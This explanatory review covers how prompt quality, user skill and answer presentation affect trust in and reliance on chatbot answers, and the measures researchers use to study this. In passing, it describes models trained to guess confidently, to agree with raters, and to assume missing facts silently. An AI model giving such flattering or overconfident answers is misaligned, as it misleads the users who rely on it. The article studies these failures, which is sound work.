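# How prompt quality and user skill affect trust in chatbot responses

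## What do prompt quality, trust and reliance mean?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. People use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products to draft letters, fix code, plan trips and ask about their health. They must decide whether to believe each answer, check it or ignore it. Psychologists and computer scientists study how people decide, and whether the decision depends on the request they wrote, what they know or how the answer looks. Much of the vocabulary in these studies comes from earlier research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls.

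### What a chatbot does with a prompt

A prompt is the text a user gives a chatbot. The chatbot uses a large language model, a program that computes which words are likely to follow the prompt, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The model first learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers adjust it to produce useful replies, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Many current chatbots also generate intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, or search the web and cite what they find.

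None of this guarantees a true answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew one. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain that a well-trained model rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can only get them right if its training text contains them often enough. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will give false dates for at least a fifth of birthdays. Those dates will still appear in grammatical sentences, because the model learned grammar well.

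Post-training could teach a model to output "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests of language models discourage this, since most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who tune a model for high scores therefore tune it to guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a second pressure, which comes from training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites evidence that large models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The wording of the answer, which is what the user sees, often doesn't reflect those signals.

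An answer can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes requests that pose a clear problem but leave out facts needed to solve it. The model may assume values for the missing facts without saying so and answer confidently. For example, a parent who asks how much paracetamol to give, but forgets to mention that the patient is six years old, may get the correct dose for an adult.

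### What makes a prompt good

Prompt quality is how fully and clearly a prompt states the goal, context and constraints that the system needs to answer well. For a tenant who wants a deposit back, a poor prompt would be "Write to my landlord about my deposit." A better one would be: "Write a letter of under 200 words asking my landlord to return my £900 tenancy deposit. I rented a flat in Leeds and moved out on 1 October. I have emailed twice and had no reply. Be polite but firm, and mention any legal deadline that applies."

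The second version adds the facts of the case, limits on length, tone and content, and a goal, which is to get the money back. The first version could equally have meant asking where the money is. "Leeds" may be the most useful word in the second version, because the rules on deposits depend on the country and the chatbot would otherwise have to assume one.

The first version is an underspecified prompt, which omits information needed for a good answer. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt as underspecified when it allows several valid but inconsistent responses. Its main example is a travel chatbot whose instructions never mention visas. The chatbot may produce an attractive itinerary, but border officials then turn the traveller away.

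Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of their requests. For two weeks they logged three junior researchers' requests to a deep research agent, a chatbot that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In 203 cases, a researcher saw an answer and then reworded the request, and in 176 of these the new wording added information. Of the 176 original requests, 45% lacked scope, such as a period, place or population; 37% lacked a precise technical term; and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as its format or the criteria for a comparison. Three people in technical fields don't represent chatbot users in general, and the method only catches omissions that somebody noticed. The categories still apply fairly well to other users' prompts. In the tenant's prompt, for example, "Leeds" is scope, "tenancy deposit"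 is the precise term and "polite but firm" is a preference. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) suggests that people often leave out such details because they seem obvious, as the flat's location does to the tenant.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure prompt quality. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 150 papers and guides and sorts their advice into 21 properties, including clarity, a suitable amount of information and explicit objectives. It finds that in most existing work, researchers judge a prompt by how well the model then scores. That approach is circular for the study of trust, because good prompts then get good answers by definition. Defining quality by what the prompt contains lets researchers test whether good prompts lead to good answers.

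Longer prompts are not always better. Yang and colleagues found that in 41.1% of cases, models almost always met requirements that the prompt did not state, so spelling out everything is partly wasted effort. Accuracy also fell by as much as 19% as they added more requirements to a single prompt. They tested the reusable instructions that developers write for products, whereas a one-off request for a letter will seldom include 19 requirements.

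### Prompting skill, evaluation skill and AI literacy

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) compares the chatbot user to a manager who delegates work. A manager has to know what they want and turn it into tasks that somebody else can carry out. They then have to judge the results and decide how far to trust their own judgement. These demands call for different abilities. Prompting skill is the ability to write and revise prompts that get good answers. Evaluation skill is the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, whether by judgement or by checking.

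Prompting skill and subject knowledge don't always go together. The tenant may write the better prompt but know nothing about housing law, and so be unable to tell from the letter whether its deadline is real. A housing lawyer might type the careless version and immediately spot a wrong deadline. The two skills probably help each other to some extent, since someone who knows a subject also knows which details matter and can correct the prompt when an answer goes wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how closely the two are linked in practice.

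AI literacy is a broader term that covers knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and judge them. Some researchers test it with questions that have right answers, and others ask people to rate themselves, which is a much weaker measure.

How often people use a chatbot and whether they think they understand it can be related to trust in opposite ways. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. Those who used it more than once a week averaged 3.43, against 2.85 for the rest. But students who reported understanding how language models work averaged 3.06, against 3.35 for those who did not or were unsure. A single score for "experience with AI" would have obscured this contrast. The second difference was barely statistically significant (p = .049) and relies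 on students' judgments of their own understanding. The survey also cannot show whether frequent use increases trust or whether people who already trust ChatGPT use it more. It did not compare students' trust with the accuracy of the answers they received, so it cannot show whose trust was justified.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "I trusted it" can describe a feeling or an action, and Bouyzourn and Birch note that studies of chatbots still define trust inconsistently. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed the definitions in use before chatbots, which variously described trust as an expectation, a willingness to act, or the vulnerable position a person is in after acting. They separated these meanings with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances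 allow. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, whereas reliance is a behaviour. With a chatbot, trust is the user's expectation that it will give good answers when it matters, and reliance is acting on an answer or adopting it.

Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but don't, because they have no time to switch it on or because doing so would take more effort than it saves. People may also rely on text they only half trust, such as a student who pastes in a paragraph with an hour left before a deadline.

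The gap makes real conversations hard to interpret. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify how people replied to chatbot answers in two large collections of conversations. Of the 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, only 28.7% asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The other 71.3% do not necessarily indicate trust, because a user who moves on may have believed the answer, looked it up elsewhere or not cared much either way. A transcript also doesn't show whether the user relied on the answer, because it ends before the user acts.

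Unlike trust and reliance, trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how capable it is at a given task. Lee and See describe trust as well calibrated when it matches that capability, as overtrust when it exceeds it, and as distrust when it falls short. Capability varies between tasks, so well-calibrated trust must vary too. A chatbot may correct grammar almost perfectly but still cite articles that do not exist, so a user who trusts it equally for both tasks will misjudge at least one of them.

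Mismatches of this kind lead to two opposite failures, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, which they found is commonly caused by frequent false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

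For chatbots the corresponding terms are over-reliance, adopting an answer that is wrong, and under-reliance, rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give an example of over-reliance in which lawyers filed a court brief with six non-existent cases that a chatbot had generated. They stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. They also use the term more broadly, to include handing over a task that a person would do better to keep. A chatbot's answer may be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and the user may adopt either or both, a complication that mostly doesn't arise with an autopilot.

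According to Lee and See, trust in a machine can rest on information about how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Chatbot users usually have little information about the first two. Few people keep a record of how often a chatbot's answers on tenancy law, for example, turned out to be correct, and nobody can follow the calculation that produced a particular sentence. Users do have the answer itself, with its tone, layout and citations. A false answer can be as polished as a true one, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users may mistake this polish for reliability.

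### From prompt to reliance

These concepts line up in a chain:

prompt → answer → impression of the answer → trust → reliance

The tenant writes a request and the chatbot returns a letter. The tenant reads it and gets the impression that it looks professional, mentions the right dates and cites a deadline. This impression raises or lowers the tenant's trust, and the tenant then posts the letter, edits it or looks up the law first. Skill can affect this process at two points. Prompting skill changes what the chatbot produces. When the tenant reads the letter, evaluation skill determines whether they respond to its content or only to its appearance.

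A better prompt can therefore raise trust in two ways. It may produce a more accurate answer, which deserves more trust, or one that is more convincing because it is more detailed and better fitted to the user's situation, but no more accurate. Suppose that chatbot letters written from vague prompts cite the correct deadline 60% of the time, and that tenants accept the deadline about as often. If better prompts raise both figures to 80%, the extra trust is justified, but not if only acceptance rises. A researcher who measures only trust can't tell these two cases apart.

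Some evidence suggests that a more detailed prompt can make an answer more relevant without making its claims better supported. Wen and colleagues removed details from benchmark questions and gave both versions to research agents. Answers to the vaguer questions met the original need less well. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them changed by only about half a percentage point for one and two points for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Another language model did the scoring, and a citation that supports a claim does not prove the claim true. Still, a user who found the answer to the more detailed prompt more relevant would have had little reason to trust its individual facts more.

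### Old models in new studies

Many experiments on trust, like many other studies of language models, used models that newer ones have since replaced. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that tested language models. Among those from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor did. In medical research, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the average lag between a model's release and the study grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. Slow publishing is only part of the reason, since Gringras (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that the typical paper tested models weaker than the best available at the time of the test.

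An error rate from a trust experiment therefore describes the answers its participants saw, not how often current chatbots are wrong. In some experiments, the researchers planted the errors. Findings about people may last longer, since a reader's response to a confident tone does not depend directly on which model produced it, although habits can change as people get used to better systems. Gabashvili similarly cautions that the release of a successor model does not by itself invalidate a result. Trust remains a problem even with better models. Someone who sees one wrong answer in fifty has less reason to check any particular answer than someone who sees one in five, and may be more likely to accept a wrong one.

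## How is appropriate trust measured?

Researchers can tell whether someone trusts a chatbot too much only if they know which of its answers were right. Most experiments therefore use questions with known answers and record what participants do with each reply. Many test systems simpler than chatbots, such as a program that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake, but the same measures work for any advice a person can accept or reject.

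### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

An answer can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Two error rates follow:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

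under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot 100 questions about housing law and 80 of the answers are right. The tenant accepts 72 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. The over-reliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the under-reliance rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Dividing the 12 accepted wrong answers by all 100 answers would give an over-reliance rate of only 12%. That figure would fall with a more accurate chatbot even if the tenant still accepted 60% of its wrong answers.

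Researchers don't all use the same denominator when they measure reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. The review defines over-reliance as the number of times people changed a right first answer to a wrong one because of the advice, divided by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The tenant's 60% can't be compared with a figure calculated this way. Sixteen of the experiments reported how often people's final decisions were correct, but that measure doesn't separate over-reliance from under-reliance, and it also depends on what people already knew.

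### Measures that need a first answer

Accepting an answer is not quite the same as relying on it. A tenant who already knows the legal deadline, and then reads it in the chatbot's letter, would have used the same date anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having participants answer each question alone, look at the AI's advice and then answer again. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

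relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person started wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person started right and the advice was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

In one experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about exactly half. One group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance (RAIR), which measures how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct AI advice, was 38.9% with highlighting and 29.6% without, a borderline difference (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance (RSR), which measures how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong,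 was similar in both groups, at 69.5% with highlighting and 71.9% without.

Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but a simpler explanation is that people seldom changed their minds. Without highlighting, they switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time, so the quality of the advice made almost no difference. With highlighting, the figures were 39% and 31%, a modest sign of better judgement.

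A change in relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR) can mislead if the other isn't reported. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to influential features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. A researcher who reported only RAIR would have concluded that the examples helped, when they may only have made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer.

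### Discrimination and willingness to accept

A user may accept many wrong answers because they can't tell them from right ones, or because they accept nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two causes. Let H be the share of right answers that a user accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that they accept, which is the over-reliance rate. Then:

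d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination is measured by d′, which is 0 when users accept right and wrong answers equally often. Willingness is measured by c, which is negative for users who lean towards accepting answers and positive for those who lean towards rejecting them.

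The tenant accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0, and c is about −0.8. A neighbour who accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would have a d′ of 0.52 + 0.52, also about 1.0, and a c of 0. The tenant's over-reliance rate is twice the neighbour's, but the two are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The neighbour isn't necessarily the better user, either. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the tenant does better whenever more than 60% of the chatbot's answers are right. When 80% are right, the tenant misjudges 20 answers in 100 and the neighbour 30. Teaching the tenant to be as wary as the neighbour would then halve the tenant's over-reliance rate but increase total mistakes.

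This is why a fall in over-reliance, for example after a classroom course, doesn't by itself show that people have become better judges of advice. Scores that combine all appropriate decisions have the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

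Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar separation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, but express it in lost points. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person sides with the AI, and compare that person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The person can lose points by siding with the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss) and by siding with it on the wrong occasions (discrimination loss).

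Suppose a user and a chatbot disagree on ten questions, of which the chatbot has six right and the user four. An ideal judge would side with the chatbot on the six it has right and score ten, one point for each correct final answer. The user sides with the chatbot seven times and is right four times, then keeps their own answer three times and is right once, for a score of five. Someone who also sided with the chatbot seven times, but chose the best occasions to do so, would score nine. The user therefore loses one point by relying on the chatbot too often and four by misjudging when to rely on it. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that good judgement could add, which is four points here because always siding with the chatbot would score six and perfect judgement would score ten.

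They applied this method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants did side with the AI too often, but that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the gap between their scores and the ideal score came from siding with the AI on the wrong questions, so persuading people to trust it less on every question would have barely improved their scores. The ideal score is a generous estimate, but a more cautious one led to the same conclusions.

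### Confidence compared with accuracy

Whether someone accepts or rejects an answer is a crude measure of how likely they think it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The 301 participants in their two main experiments each read 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, older models from OpenAI and Google, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

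The researchers also extracted the models' own confidence, which participants never saw. For the exam questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

The researchers compared both kinds of confidence with the truth in two ways. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. If people give a group of answers a 90% chance of being right but only 60% are, the error for that group is 0.30. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. If someone rates every answer at 55% and 55% are right, their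 calibration error is zero, but their ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

| | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
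| AUC, PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

On the exam questions, people were much worse calibrated than the models, mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. This calibration gap was small for trivia. People's ratings separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than guessing, so the discrimination gap was large for all three models. Under the usual statistical assumptions, their AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, compared with about 1 for the models' own confidence.

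Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted examples at every level of model confidence, so they included an unusual number of hard questions. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the selected questions, compared with 63% of the full set. A participant who correctly guessed its accuracy on the full set would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people struggled to tell which answers were wrong.

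The second experiment varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and there were three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and the level of confidence. People gave higher ratings when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. But the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra text made people more trusting without helping them spot errors.

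In this experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which they did, such as those where "I am not sure" went with low model confidence. Both gaps narrowed, as the last column of the table shows. This was a simulation, not a new test. The researchers also picked the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data, which probably makes the result look better than it should. Still, averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, both better than with default explanations.

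Matched wording did not help people answer the questions correctly. Participants in the exam-question experiments also chose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people find a better one, at least when they know little about the subject and can't look it up.

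How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones also limits how much honest wording can help users. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that on realistic factual questions, the AUC for this separation is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one of its examples, a model would have to withhold over half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Even a user who doubted an answer exactly when it came with "I am not sure" would therefore accept some wrong answers and doubt many right ones.

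### When checking pays

Outside an experiment, a user who doubts an answer can check it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs as well as on how far they trust the answer. Checking pays when:

cost of checking < chance of error × chance of catching it × loss from an uncaught error

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error takes 60 minutes to fix. If 95% of the chatbot's answers are right, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, slightly more than the time it takes. If 98% are right, it saves only 0.96 minutes, so checking is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is an accuracy of just under 96%.

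A user who sensibly stops checking a chatbot that is 98% accurate may then accept every wrong answer, which is an over-reliance rate of 100%. We can't tell this user from a careless one by the rate alone. Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If an uncaught error wasted ten hours, a check would save an average of 9.6 minutes even at 98% accuracy, so the tenant should look up the legal deadline before posting the letter.

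Evaluation skill affects whether checking is worthwhile because it lets people choose which answers to check. Suppose that 98% of answers are right, but half of the errors fall among the 10% of answers that a user finds suspicious. Then one in ten suspicious answers is wrong, and checking each of them saves 4.8 minutes on average. Checking the rest saves only about half a minute each, so the user can skip those checks.

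According to Raees and Papangelis, people seem to over-rely on AI less when a right answer matters to them, as when they want to avoid sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. In many experiments the stakes are low, as in the tweet task. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, paid participants an extra 12 cents for each correct decision. Such studies may therefore exaggerate how uncritical people are when an error would have consequences for them.

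### What questionnaires measure

A questionnaire is much cheaper than an experiment with an answer key, and it lets researchers ask about trust directly. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", from 1 to 7. Answers to the four items were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this consistency) of 0.89 out of 1. A single question is quicker, but its wording affects the result more, and researchers can't check its consistency by comparing answers across items. Even a consistent scale may not predict reliance. Average trust was almost the same with highlighted words (4.40) as without them (4.45), although highlighting made people more likely to take correct advice.

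When trust and reliance are correlated, the correlation is often moderate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on the AI more also followed its advice more often (r = 0.43), but their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People who based their decisions on the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the AI. A low self-reported reliance score may therefore come from someone who uses the system carefully rather than someone who rejects it.

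Questionnaire results and behaviour might differ for several reasons. Questionnaires usually measure trust in the system in general, after the task, whereas people rely on one answer at a time. People may also rely on answers they only half trust, to save time or, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, to explore what a system can do. And some of the advice people accept just repeats what they already thought.

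Perceived trust calibration is a weaker measure still, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. Some researchers, including some who study tools that coach people in writing prompts, ask participants whether their trust matched the system's quality. A tenant who accepts a false deadline and never finds out will sincerely say that their trust was well placed. People's views of their own expertise may not help much either. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who thought they knew a topic well had an AUC of 0.60 for GPT-3.5's answers, and the others had 0.58, a difference that could easily be chance. The probability ratings in that study were also self-reports, but the researchers could check each one against whether the answer was correct.

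### Writing, advice and study

Many people use chatbots for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a cover letter or deciding whether to move in with a partner. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly developed their measures for tasks with fixed choices and have barely explored what should replace them for generated text. Researchers can record whether people follow personal and moral advice, but often can't say whether they should have. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system, and that they scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Accepting advice is therefore poor evidence that someone found the reasoning sound.

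For writing tasks, researchers can measure how closely a person's text resembles the AI's. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete an analytical and a creative task about it. Those who received help saw a complete AI answer for the analytical task, but only key points and a suggested structure for the creative one. Welzel and Vincent compared every text with the AI's suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. Texts by people who had never seen the suggestion were needed as a baseline, because two people who write about the same story will use some of the same words anyway.

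Participants who saw the complete answer wrote texts that were closer to it in wording and sentiment. Complete answers appeared only in the analytical task, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the form of help from that of the type of task. Similarity is also not the same as over-reliance, because the researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy and a participant who borrowed heavily may have improved their text. To detect over-reliance, a study would have to include flawed suggestions and test whether people copied the flaws.

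Researchers can also read real conversations and code what happened. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied 182 students at a US university who used ChatGPT-4 during science, economics and public health quizzes in autumn 2023. Students often consult a chatbot before they have an answer of their own, so measures such as RAIR don't work here. The researchers instead coded each of 315 conversations for whether ChatGPT's answer was correct, whether it addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was correct.

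ChatGPT gave wrong answers in 18% of conversations (56). Zheng and colleagues concluded that students did not over-rely on it, partly because more students failed after ignoring good advice (46 cases) than after following bad or irrelevant advice (14 cases). But good advice was far more common than bad, so comparing these counts is unfair. The rates give weaker support for the conclusion, since students followed 62% of the right and relevant answers (131 of 212) and 54% of the wrong ones (30 of 56). That difference could be due to chance and corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2.

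The coding adds uncertainty. The language model GPT-4o assigned the first three labels and agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time on a test set of fewer than 30 conversations. If each label were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right in about 61% of conversations. "Following" an answer is also hard to define. One student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy, received the right one and then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because they forgot to convert the temperature to kelvin. The researchers classified this as correct advice that the student followed but misapplied, yet they wrote in a note on the example that the student did not follow it.

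The question about relevance is particularly useful for studying prompts. One student asked whether "this" could be solved with L'Hôpital's rule, a method from calculus, but did not include the problem, and ChatGPT replied that it needed to see it. In 47 of the 315 conversations, ChatGPT's answer was correct but didn't address the student's question, and students followed only two of these answers. Without the question about relevance, the other 45 would have counted as under-reliance, even though in cases like the L'Hôpital example the student had no usable advice to reject.

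## Do better prompts produce better answers, and can users tell?

Experiments with images, medical questions and schoolwork show that better prompts tend to produce better answers. However, people often leave out important details, and little on the screen alerts them. When the student forgot to include the calculus problem, ChatGPT asked for it, but chatbots usually answer incomplete prompts without asking for what's missing.

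### Recreating a picture

It is hard to separate a prompt's effect from the model's, because people write differently when the model changes. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, separated the two effects using image generators, programs that turn a written description into a picture. In December 2023 they showed each of 1,893 people a target image and asked them to recreate it in at least ten attempts, with a bonus for the best fifth. They randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which the language model GPT-4 first rewrote each prompt. Participants didn't know their prompts might be rewritten.

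A separate program scored how closely each image resembled the target, with 1 for a perfect match. Without the rewriting, DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer. The share of nouns and adjectives stayed the same, which suggests the extra words added description rather than padding.

The researchers ran each group's prompts through both models to find out how much the new prompts mattered. The table shows the change in similarity compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

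| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 (baseline) | +0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

About half of the gain therefore came from the newer model and half from the prompts people wrote for it. Those prompts made no measurable difference on DALL-E 2, apparently because it couldn't use the extra detail, so how much a better prompt helps depends on the model.

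Automatic rewriting undid much of the benefit. People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote still beat DALL-E 2 users, but by only 0.0069. MIT Sloan's *Study*, a news summary of the experiment, describes this as a 58% fall in performance, but the 58% fall was in the advantage over DALL-E 2. GPT-4 often added details or subtly changed the meaning, which might help someone who wants an attractive picture, but these participants wanted a particular one.

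Jahani and colleagues also use a simple model to predict who gains most from an upgrade. The quality of the result is:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capability, s is the user's prompting skill and x is the effort they put in. If a user needs a quality gain of at least k to justify each unit of effort, improving the prompt is worthwhile until quality reaches 1 − k/(θs). Suppose k is 0.1 and an upgrade doubles θ from 0.5 to 1. Quality then rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for a user with a skill of 0.5 and from 0.8 to 0.9 for a user with a skill of 1, so the gap between them halves. In the experiment, the people who performed worst also gained the most from DALL-E 3, but the part of the gain that came from adapting prompts didn't measurably differ with skill.

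After each attempt, these participants could compare their image with the target, see what was wrong and change the prompt. Chatbot users usually lack this advantage. For example, a tenant who asks for a letter has no correct version to compare it with.

### Describing symptoms

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested a task without that kind of feedback. They gave 1,298 people in the UK a medical scenario written by doctors and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it. 404 Media reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

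When the researchers entered the full scenario themselves, the chatbots identified the condition 94% of the time, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. People who used the chatbots identified it about 34% of the time and chose the right course of action less than half the time. They did no better than the control group, who mostly searched Google.

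When the researchers read the conversations, they attributed about half of the mistakes to users entering too little information or leaving out the most relevant symptoms. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant hadn't said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones. Participants had all these facts in their scenario, but University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that they often didn't know which ones the chatbot needed.

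Better prompts would not have fixed everything. The chatbots often mixed good and bad recommendations, and participants struggled to tell them apart, which is a problem of skill in evaluating answers. The two success rates also measure different things, since 94% is how often the chatbot named the condition and 34% is how often people named it after reading the chatbot's answers. Even with the full scenario, the chatbots had trouble distinguishing emergencies from problems that could wait.

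A poor answer can result from both the prompt and the model's own weaknesses, as two participants with the same scenario show. One described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The other added that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that participant to go to the emergency room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told The New York Times. But those words also conveyed a medical fact, the sudden onset, which the first participant had left out. GPT-4o could still have done better, since a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are warning signs of meningitis even without a sudden onset. Its answer to the first participant sounded sympathetic and sensible, and gave no hint that the speed of onset mattered.

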